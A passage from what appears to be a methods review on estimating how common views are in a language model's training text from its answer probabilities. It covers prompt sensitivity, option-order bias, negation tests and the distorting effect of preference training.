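The researchers searched each corpus for two topic keywords and the names of the parties. For a case about executions, these were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept documents under 4,000 words, which left 57 to 2,005 per case in Dolma. Llama-3-70B then rated each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5, and they converted the average rating into a probability. In a check on 60 or 80 documents (the paper gives both numbers), the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68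 with a person's.

An average rating can differ from the share of documents that support a view. If 60% of documents score 4 and 40% score 2, the average is 3.2, which a linear conversion turns into a probability of 55% rather than 60%. Ratings for single cases can also look odd. In *Trump v. Vance*, the Court ruled that state prosecutors could seek a sitting president's tax records. The Dolma documents averaged 1.51, or strongly against the ruling, even though 61% of the surveyed public supported it and the corpus has nearly three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Llama may have misclassified which side the documents took.

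Each model answered each case 30 times. Two versions of OLMo-7B, the only models known to have trained on exactly the Dolma corpus, correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with the public, Democrats or Republicans. Xu and colleagues also ran a test designed to compare two correlations that involve the same model, and it confirmed that OLMo correlated more strongly with Dolma than with these groups.

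Results for other models were less clear. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a rough stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats. These correlations are too close to show which one it matches better. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public.

A more serious limitation for prevalence estimates is that all eight models were instruction-tuned. None of these correlations comes from a base model, and a tuned model's answer to a question about abortion may depend heavily on its later training. Xu and colleagues checked for this influence and found no significant correlation with OLMo's tuning data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the instruction data, and only 10 in the preference data. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

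### Why a high correlation doesn't mean equal shares

Suppose a model's estimate depends on the share of the text in a straight line:

$$\text{estimate} = a + b \times \text{share}$$

Frequency matching requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, but the correlation is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, for any value of $a$ and any positive value of $b$. The correlation can therefore be high without frequency matching.

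The next table shows the Dolma shares from the classifier alongside two invented models. One model moves every share four fifths of the way towards 50%, and the other moves nearly every share close to 0% or 100%.

| Policy | Share of the text in favour | Compressed model | Exaggerating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 92% | 58% | 99% |
| Social welfare | 89% | 58% | 99% |
| Liberal society | 88% | 58% | 99% |
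| Open foreign policy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Law and order | 41% | 48% | 1% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 30% | 46% | 1% |
| Liberal economic policy | 28% | 46% | 1% |
| Restrictive financial policy | 22% | 44% | 1% |
| Correlation with the text | | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both models have higher correlations than any that Ceron and colleagues measured, but their probabilities would be badly wrong as estimates of prevalence. When the compressed model gives a view a probability of 58%, about 90% of the text favours it, and 41% of the text might favour a view to which the exaggerating model gives only 1%.

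A high correlation is especially easy to get with these eight policies, because three are near 90% and the other five are at 50% or below. A model that gave 60% to each of the three and 40% to each of the five would reach a correlation of 0.96 without distinguishing between policies within either group.

OLMo2 shows the same thing with real data. The base model leaned weakly and the tuned versions leaned much more strongly, but the correlation with the text barely changed between them. The pretraining, instruction and preference data have similar stances on most of the policies, so the base and tuned models can't both match the shares of each stance in the text, and the correlation doesn't show which is closer.

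In controlled experiments too, models' estimates follow the order of the true shares but get their size wrong. In Krestnikov's test with random errors, the models' estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the three training shares tested, but were up to 16 points too high. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found something similar using human answers instead of corpus counts. People filled in the next word of a sentence, and the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters correlated best with how often they chose each word, but its probabilities clearly differed from those frequencies.

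A study of prevalence should therefore report the slope, the intercept and the average error in percentage points. The correlations support the weaker claim that a model tends to put broad policies in roughly the right order. That order can help a researcher choose test questions, provided they have another way to locate the 50% mark.

### Counting words instead of views

Researchers can avoid stance classifiers altogether by counting exact strings. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, and an n-gram probability is a share of the text:

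$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{\text{times the word follows the phrase}}{\text{times the phrase occurs}}$$

This is the quantity that frequency matching is about, for one wording at a time.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared models' log-probabilities for tens of thousands of words with n-gram probabilities computed from each model's own training corpus. The words appeared in sentences that the corpora did not contain. The comparison covered 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, from the start of training to the end.

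Early in training, three things explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model: how common the word is overall, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. The figure then fell, most of all in the largest models, but stayed at 50% or higher. The models' predictions may still have matched the training text as closely after the fall, because larger models make better use of long contexts, and counts of five-word phrases miss anything a model learned from words before those five.

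Even late in training, models still gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified. If one view's answer is a common word and its rival's is a rare one, the estimate may lean towards the common word for that reason alone.

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired phrases from questions with related phrases from their answers. They measured how often documents in the Pile that contain the question phrase also contain the answer phrase. They then ranked the pairs by this rate and by the probability that Pythia models assigned to the answer phrase. The two rankings agreed best for trivia questions, and the agreement grew with model size. It was weaker for a broad exam benchmark and not significant for translation.

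Whether antiperspirants cause cancer is more like a trivia question than a translation exercise, so this result is mildly encouraging. But neither a pair count nor a keyword search can separate pages that assert a claim from pages that debunk it.

### Why probabilities are poor at counting facts

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict all this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They tried to predict how many times a term occurs in a model's training text, and log-probabilities helped little.

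Their examples were undisputed facts, such as John Lennon being a lead singer of the Beatles. One predictor used the log-probability of the right answer and how often the model answered correctly. The other used measurements of the model's internal representations, mainly how well a linear function could map the representation of "John Lennon" to that of "The Beatles". They fitted each predictor on one model, either OLMo-7B or GPT-J, and tested it on the other. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

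| Predictor | Single term, tested on GPT-J | Single term, tested on OLMo | Pair of terms, tested on GPT-J | Pair of terms, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representations | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Log-probabilities | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

Log-probabilities gave better estimates than the constant guess in only two of the four tests. Internal representations gave clearly better estimates for single terms on GPT-J, and the improvements were smaller elsewhere.

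This tests absolute counts, however, whereas a prevalence estimate is a relative share. A model that matches corpus frequencies perfectly gives "yes" a probability of 43% whether the corpus contains 43 cases of "yes" and 57 of "no" or a thousand times as many of each, because the total cancels out in the division. For an undisputed fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, the share is close to 100% whether the corpus states it a thousand times or a million. Such a model would therefore do badly on Merullo and colleagues' task, so their result is not evidence against frequency matching.

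A high probability for an answer means only that most of the text on the topic supports that answer, not that the topic comes up often in the corpus.

Researchers might be able to use the internal measurements to tell whether a 60/40 split comes from divided text or from a topic the model barely learned, which they can't tell from probabilities alone. In OLMo-7B, the linear pattern appeared reliably for a type of fact once its pairs of terms occurred together about 1,000 times on average. For GPT-J, the threshold was about 2,000. If researchers found a similar signal for disputed claims, they could set aside estimates for topics on which the model had seen too little text.

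Nobody has shown that answer probabilities can be used to estimate how common an opinion is in training text, and the current method is crude even for facts. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the training corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 occurrences from a prompt about Prince William's mother and 131 from a prompt about Prince Harry's.

### Party manifestos and speeches

Another approach is to score whole political texts instead of answers to questions. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured the perplexity of ten models on manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well.

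Each of five party families received 0 to 4 points in each of ten languages, with 4 for the most predictable texts. Equal treatment would give every family an average of 2. With base models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points, and nationalist and radical right parties 0.4 to 0.7. In speeches from the European Parliament, the perplexities of base and tuned models correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, so tuning hardly changed which parties' texts were easy to predict.

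This fits with corpora that lean left, but predictability did not fall steadily from left to right. In the European Parliament, the large centre-left and centre-right groups were among the most predictable, while the radical left, the greens and the liberals were less predictable. Large mainstream parties may have more text online, or they may use more stock phrases. Lerner and Yvon couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

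The size of the differences also shows that the probability of a long text can't be converted into a share of opinion. Under the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, speeches by Portugal's Socialist Party averaged 521 bits, and speeches of similar length by the far-right party Chega averaged 592. Each extra bit halves the probability, so the 71-bit gap makes a typical Socialist speech over $10^{21}$ times as probable as a typical Chega speech, but socialist views are not $10^{21}$ times as common. Most of the gap comes from hundreds of small differences in vocabulary and phrasing that are unrelated to how many writers share the party's views.

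### Models trained only on old text

Historical models offer a more extreme comparison because their training text ends at a known date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. This model and other historical models gave lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while a modern Llama model's probabilities changed little from period to period. Some modern text still gets into the training data through library stamps and editors' notes. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, can name the US president of 1936.

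Training on old text also works better than asking a modern model to imitate it. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had models continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, and a classifier estimated the date of each continuation. For a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, the spread of estimated dates was nearly the same as for real passages, with a divergence of 0.006, where 0 means identical. GPT-4o's divergence was 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty.

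This suggests that a prompt may not reliably pick out one kind of source, such as the forums or textbooks in the earlier example. GPT-4o has had a lot of training after pretraining, so a base model might follow such a prompt better.

How researchers read a model's answers matters a great deal. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. They tested models both by scoring prepared answers and by letting the models write their own.

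| Model | Method | Missing text | Period passages | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 base | Scored | 40% | 25% | 44% |
| Talkie base, trained on web text | Scored | 18% | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Scored | 11% | 9% | 38% |
| Talkie-1930 base | Generated | 2 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, tuned | Generated | 19 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Generated | 93 | 71 | 96 |

(The generated answers have a different marking scheme, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.)

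Talkie-1930 did best when the researchers scored answers by their probabilities. It beat a model of the same size trained on web text in all three categories, which is good evidence that the corpus shapes the probabilities. When the models had to write their own answers, it did much worse than the commercial models. A base model has little training in following complicated instructions, so it can fail at this task even if its probabilities reflect its corpus. GPT-6 Astra needs only one convincing answer to do well, but a paragraph that convincingly imitates 1884 writing doesn't show that the model's probabilities reflect how common that opinion was in 1884.

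The scored half of the test is the relevant one for prevalence estimates, but many of its prepared answers were long, so their style had a large effect on their probability. Modern models sometimes did worse than chance because the wrong answers sounded more modern than the right ones. If two rival views come from writers with different styles, the probabilities of long answers will partly reflect style. *Chronologic* also found no model good enough yet to track how the probability of a statement changes between periods or genres.

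Historical models could still provide a cleaner test of frequency matching than any described so far. Around 1910, for instance, many writers blamed the disease beriberi on a fungus instead of a poor diet. A researcher could count how many passages in the training books gave each cause, then compare each cause's share with the probability assigned to it by a base model trained on those books. The model would have no instruction tuning, and the two explanations are short enough to score directly. The result would apply only to printed books, which make up over 99% of the training text in Luo and colleagues' model.

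## How wording, format and answer order change the estimate

Rewording a question usually changes the estimate, even though the corpus stays the same. Some of this change is correct, because the new prompt can point to a different kind of text with a different mix of views. The rest is error, often much larger than the sampling error. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) reviewed over 250 studies of models without task-specific training and concluded that predictions depend heavily on context and that slight changes in phrasing can make the output false or offensive.

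### Which changes should matter

| Change to the prompt | Should the estimate move? |
|---|---|
| A forum thread becomes an encyclopedia entry | Yes, if the two kinds of source disagree |
| English becomes Chinese | Yes, if writers in the two languages disagree |
| "Underarm" becomes "axillary" | Perhaps, since medical writers prefer the second word |
| "Cause" becomes "lead to" | Hardly |
| "Yes or no" becomes "no or yes" | No |
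| An answer moves from option A to option B | No |

The third row is harder to interpret because the change in wording may call for a different estimate. If the pages that use "axillary" reject the claim more often, a lower estimate after that word is correct. With an open corpus, a researcher could check this by counting views separately on the pages that use each word. This isn't possible with a private corpus, so the order of the options and their letters give the cleanest measure of error, since almost nothing that people write about antiperspirants depends on which answer an exam lists first.

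### Measuring sensitivity to paraphrase

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much answers change when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning, in *Mapping from Meaning*. For example, they paraphrased "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They took 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and sampled 12 answers per question, divided among two to six paraphrases.

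They then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that puts answers with similar meanings close together. The total variance of these vectors has two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{average variance within a paraphrase} + \text{variance between paraphrases}$$

Their measure of prompt sensitivity is the second part divided by the total. With $n$ answers per paraphrase, even a model that ignores phrasing should score about $1/n$, because small samples of answers to different paraphrases will differ by chance.

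| Paraphrases × answers each | Score if phrasing had no effect | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The two models, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, were both above the no-effect score in all eight comparisons. The chat version scored higher than the base version each time.

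Cox and colleagues also tested how well the spread of a model's answers predicts whether it is right, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On TriviaQA, using six paraphrases instead of one raised the chat model's score from 79.2 to 83.6, but the base model's score rose only from 87.5 to 88.1. They conclude that the base model's answers to a single phrasing already reflect its uncertainty fairly well. This result is encouraging for prevalence estimates, although factual questions are an easier case than disputed claims.

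A prevalence study should report the shift in percentage points rather than the ratio, which measures the effect of phrasing relative to the total spread. Suppose a rewording moves a base model from 45% to 55% on some answer, and a chat model from 88% to 98%. Both shifts are 10 points, but the variance between prompts is 1% of the total for the base model and nearly 4% for the chat model, whose answers vary less to begin with. Preference training tends to narrow a model's answers, which may explain part of the chat model's higher ratio. The sampling temperature of 0.6 also narrows the spread within each paraphrase, which would raise the ratio for both models.

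### Newer models

A later paper, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared 50 open models, including the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families. Almost all of the tuned versions were less sensitive to prompt changes than their base versions, so the results don't support a general rule that base models are steadier. The main test changed only details such as capital letters and separators, but the result also held for paraphrases. The paper's sensitivity measure is based on how much each combination of words in the question contributes to the right answer. Lower sensitivity on this measure goes with more consistent answers, but the measure doesn't give the size of the shift in probability.

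Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found the opposite in many cases. They tuned five base models on three datasets and measured how misspellings, rewordings and format changes affected the likelihood of the models' responses. Conventional tuning often made a model more sensitive than its base version, and for Llama-3-8B it did so on all three datasets. Giving less weight to the response tokens in the loss consistently reduced the sensitivity. The effect of tuning on sensitivity therefore depends on the tuning recipe, and probably also on how sensitivity is measured.

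A comparison of base and tuned models can depend on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports six cases in which a tuned model's answers discriminated significantly less well than its base model's. Three of the six differences did not hold with another wording of the prompt. For OLMo 2, the change from base to tuned model was −0.32 with one wording and +0.18 with the other.

Model size has a more consistent effect. Larger models are generally steadier, while small ones can be very erratic. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B ten paraphrases of the same instruction for ranking search results, and the model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The larger Qwen3 models' scores varied much less.

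Models' answers to questions of opinion vary more with the prompt than their answers to questions of fact. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned models from four families on both kinds of question. The table gives the average share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question.

| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
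|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 94% | 93% |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 94% | 89% |
| New option labels | 83% | 77% |
| Layout and punctuation | 87% | 74% |

Changing the layout affected opinion answers more than paraphrasing did, so a researcher who varies only the wording will miss much of the error. These figures also understate the problem for prevalence estimates, because Kamal and colleagues recorded only the top answer. An answer whose probability rose from 55% to 95% would count as perfectly consistent. They report much lower consistency when the options change order (33% for opinion questions), but they don't describe matching the shuffled letters back to the original opinions. If they didn't match them, a model that kept to one opinion would look inconsistent, so the 33% figure may be unreliable.

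### Letters and positions

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) provides the best evidence on option order in base models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and compared the probabilities of the option letters after each question.

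With the options in their original order, a model's answers were spread out by about the same amount whatever the question. The population divides almost evenly on a question about sex, while most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, yet the models' answers to these two questions had a surprisingly similar spread.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answer options, every model tended to pick the one labelled A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer often picked it almost regardless of its content. They then shuffled the letters and the positions separately. Both affected the answers, but the letter usually had the stronger effect, especially in small models. They suspected that this was because "A" often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", which also often begins a sentence, the small models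 tended to pick "I" instead. Labels such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the effect of the letter but increased the effect of position, so changing the labels doesn't solve the problem.

The base models' answers, averaged over the possible option orders, were close to an even split on every question at every model size. Eight other prompt styles gave similar results. All eight still listed the options, however, so these results provide little evidence about short answers scored after an ordinary sentence.

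The finding is also slightly weaker than it sounds. The study measured evenness by entropy, scaled so that an even split scores 1, but a 43/57 split still scores 0.99 and a 40/60 split scores 0.97. Scores near 1 therefore rule out the lopsided answers that some census questions should produce, but not a modest lean toward one answer.

Two later studies, both of tuned models, found a preference for later options instead. In Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, nine models answered 62 questions from the World Values Survey, 25 times per version. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to 189% for eight of them, while Llama-3.1-8B, an outlier, chose the last option over 20 times as often. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports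 that reversing the answer order moved a small Phi-3 model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, also towards later options. Since some models favour the first letter and others the last position, no standard correction will work for all of them.

### What averaging over orders does to the estimate

The usual remedy for order effects is to show the options in both orders and average the results, but the average alone can be misleading. Suppose a model puts 80% on option A whether A is "Yes" or "No". "Yes" then gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, for an average of 50%. This 50% results from the model's preference for A and is not evidence that the training text is evenly divided.

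Averaging probabilities can also shrink a real majority. Suppose the text would lead a model to favour "yes" with odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that listing an answer as option A multiplies its odds by some factor, and listing it as option B divides them by the same factor.

| Effect of the letter on the odds | "Yes" as option A | "Yes" as option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
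| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Factor of 10 | 98% | 29% | 63% |
| Factor of 100 | 99.8% | 4% | 52% |

Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root recovers the original figure. In the second row the odds are 40 and 0.4, so the result is √(40 × 0.4) = 4, which is 80% again. This method assumes that the letter has the same effect on the odds in both orders. That is a simplification, but when the letter effect is large, the result is probably closer to the truth than a plain average. This also suggests that the small models in the census study may have held more information about the questions than their averaged answers show. The explanation is less convincing for the larger base models, which had a weaker preference for A.

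If the two orders give 98% and 29%, the best course is to drop the list of options altogether and score short answers instead.

### Accepting a claim and its opposite

A model that agreed with every statement would pass any paraphrase test. To find out whether a claim's content affects the answer, a researcher also needs to change the claim in a way that should reverse the answer.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) made such changes to the 239 policy statements later used in the comparison with Dolma. Each statement had three paraphrases, a version negated with "not", and a version with the opposite meaning but no negation, usually made by changing the verb. They tested six tuned models, and six students answered 50 of the statements for comparison. The table shows agreement with the answer to the original statement, where 1 means the same answer every time,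 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean that answers tended to reverse.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| People | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students on paraphrases but only about half as consistent on negations. The base models gave no reliable answers. Their answers were similarly inconsistent in the later comparison, which made their leanings look weak.

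The effect on an estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose a base model agrees with "antiperspirants cause breast cancer" 75% of the time and with "antiperspirants do not cause breast cancer" 65% of the time. The first figure alone suggests that 75% of the text supports the claim, and the second suggests 35%. If $p$ is the agreement with the claim and $n$ the agreement with its negation, one way to combine them is

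$$\text{estimate} = \frac{p + (1 - n)}{2}$$

which gives 55%. In a consistent model $p$ and $n$ would add up to 100%, but here they add up to 140%. That total belongs next to the estimate, because a model that agreed with both statements 95% of the time would also produce a respectable-looking 50%.

Some of the excess may be real. The sentence "antiperspirants do not cause breast cancer" appears mostly on pages that debunk the myth, so a prompt containing it may select for those pages. A prompt avoids this if it asserts neither side.

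A yes-or-no question has its own bias, even though it asserts neither side. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that recasting questions in yes-or-no form significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. People tend to agree when asked whether they agree, but in English the models leaned towards "no". According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), current tuned and reasoning models still have extreme leanings towards one answer. A base model trained on many FAQ pages could lean either way, so its leaning has to be measured.

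### The content-free control

Researchers can measure a model's preference for "yes" regardless of the question by replacing the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and keeping the rest of the prompt. Any preference for "yes" that remains can't come from the question. Zhao and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as a correction for classification tasks. The researcher divides each answer's probability by its probability after the empty question, then rescales the results.

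In the running example, "yes" has 0.24 and "no" has 0.36. If the empty question gives them 0.30 and 0.20, the corrected odds of "yes" are

$$\frac{0.24 / 0.36}{0.30 / 0.20} = 0.44$$

and the estimate falls from 40% to 31%.

This correction can make a prevalence estimate less accurate, for the same reason as Holtzman and colleagues' division by a neutral fragment. If 60% of all yes-or-no questions in a corpus get the answer "yes" but only 43% of those about antiperspirants do, a perfect model of the corpus would give 43% for antiperspirants, and the correction would lower this to 33%. The general popularity of "yes" is a fact about the text, and the model's estimate is already conditioned on the question.

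Using the empty prompt to detect a problem is safer than dividing by its probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% after "N/A" and between 58% and 62% for fifty different claims, the estimates contain almost no information about the claims. Dividing is easier to justify for option letters, since a preference for A is unrelated to any view, but showing the options in both orders addresses that preference more directly.

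### Combining several prompts

A usable procedure for one claim is:

1. Choose at least three kinds of document, such as a forum thread, a news article and an encyclopedia entry, and write an opening for each.
2. Write about five paraphrases of every opening, and read them to check that the meaning is the same.
3. If a prompt lists options, run it in both orders. If it asks for agreement, run the negation too. Combine each pair into one figure.
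4. Run every format with an empty question.
5. Score or sample answers in the same way for every prompt.
6. Average the paraphrases within each kind of document, and report the kinds separately before combining them.
7. Publish the figure for each prompt, the gaps between orders, the negation totals, the leftover probability and the sampling error.

Base models often need worked examples before they answer. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), they gave far more invalid answers than tuned models and tended to list several options. Qin and colleagues found that a single example in the prompt removed much of the sensitivity to format. But examples also introduce bias, because models favour the answer that appears most often or most recently in them. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers and rotating their order helps. Examples also carry formatting, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through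 a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tests base models on two versions of the same three examples, one with the list markers and emphasis removed.

The individual figures in the last step are worth publishing because an average can hide them. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that different types of paraphrase can shift a model's accuracy in opposite directions, so the average shows little effect. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that automatically applies reworded questions and reordered options to a whole questionnaire.

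Suppose four prompts give 55%, 62%, 71% and 80% for the same view, with 2,000 usable answers each. The average is 67%, with a standard error of 0.5 points if only sampling error is counted. That suggests a range of 66% to 68%, but all four results fall outside it.

The standard deviation between the prompts is about 11 points. With $k$ prompts, $n$ answers to each and a standard deviation $\tau$ between prompts, the standard error of the average is

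$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, which is already tiny here.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 5.4 points |
| 16 | 500 | 8,000 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 1.8 points |

Spreading the original 8,000 answers over 40 prompts would cut the error by two thirds, whereas collecting fifty times as many answers to the same four prompts would barely reduce it. Four prompts give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval has to extend more than two standard errors either side of the mean. It runs from just under 50% to 84%, so these prompts don't quite establish that most of the text supports the view.

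The smaller standard errors are also valid only if the prompts are a fair sample of the ways the topic comes up in the corpus. If all forty prompts read like exam questions, the average would be precise for exam papers but may not hold for the rest of the corpus.

The four figures should be read differently if the first two came from encyclopedia-style prompts and the last two from forum-style ones. The encyclopedia prompts average 58.5% and the forum prompts 75.5%. This 17-point gap may be a real difference between the sources, while the gaps of 7 and 9 points within each pair are more likely to be error. A researcher who knows how much of the relevant text comes from each source can weight the two averages accordingly. Otherwise, it is better to publish both averages than to call 67% the share for the whole corpus.

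## How instruction tuning and preference training distort the estimate

Averaging over many prompts removes much of the error from wording, but not the error from instruction tuning or preference training, because this training can push the answers to every prompt in the same direction.

### What preference training aims for

Preference training gives each answer a score, called a reward, and looks for the probabilities with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

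$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability and $r(y)$ is the reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ has to be the same for every answer. This gives

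$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof.) For two rival answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\text{reward gap}/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model gives one answer 60% and its rival 40%.

| Answer with the higher reward | Reward gap | β | New share of the 60% answer |
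|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Any | 60% |
| The 60% answer | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| The 60% answer | 1 | 0.1 | 99.997% |
| The 40% answer | 1 | 0.5 | 17% |

In the second row, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1 (1.5 × 2.72). In the last row, the minority answer rises from 40% to 83%, so a researcher who estimated from the tuned model's probabilities would be wrong about which view is more common.

(Papers differ in notation. For Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

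### Why the base share can't be recovered

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as a prior belief that the reward then updates. The problem for prevalence estimates is that the researcher wants the prior but sees only the result of the update. Many combinations of base share and reward gap lead to the same tuned share. All of these give 80%:

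| Base share | Reward gap divided by β |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −1.56 |

Even a good estimate of the reward doesn't help much. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, so a researcher trying to recover the original 60% could get anything from 36% to 80%.

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in the ratio between the tuned and starting probabilities, so calculating the reward gap requires the starting probabilities that the researcher is trying to find. Most developers also run instruction tuning before preference training, so $\pi_0$ is the instruction-tuned model's probability. Even a perfect correction for preference training would therefore not recover the base model's probability.

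Raising the temperature can't fix this either, because it only moves the shares towards an even split. At a temperature of 2.5, the wrong answer's share in the example falls from 83% to 65%, which is still the larger share.

### Small majorities of raters

A typical reward model learns from pairs of answers, and the gap it learns between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, substitute this into the formula. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to its only rival, the optimum is

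$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. At $\beta$ = 0.1, if the starting model is evenly split between two answers and 80% of raters prefer one, that answer's probability rises to 99.9999%. If the model instead starts with a 60/40 split and 60% of raters prefer its less likely answer, that answer's probability rises from 40% to 97%.

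Raters' slight preferences between synonyms have the same effect, so the optimum also favours one wording over others that mean the same. A researcher who scores "no link" may therefore have picked a phrase that training made rare, even if the model still often expresses that view in different words.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, because one number controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and says the penalty only opposes the collapse. Both explanations fit the formula and predict a large distortion when $\beta$ is small.

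The concentration can also occur when training works as intended. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to make the training target itself concentrated. With equal rewards, the formula keeps the old odds, so an answer that was 100 times as likely as another correct one stays 100 times as likely. This limits the variety of answers, but it preserves prevalence estimates whenever two views receive the same reward.

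Slocum and colleagues propose a fix that rewards variety separately. At one setting, the model reproduces the raters' preferences in proportion, weighted by the starting model. Its answers would be more varied but would still partly reflect what raters like rather than what the corpus contains.

All these results describe the end point of training. Real training runs can stop well short of it, so researchers have to measure the size of the distortion experimentally.

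### Random numbers and hiding places

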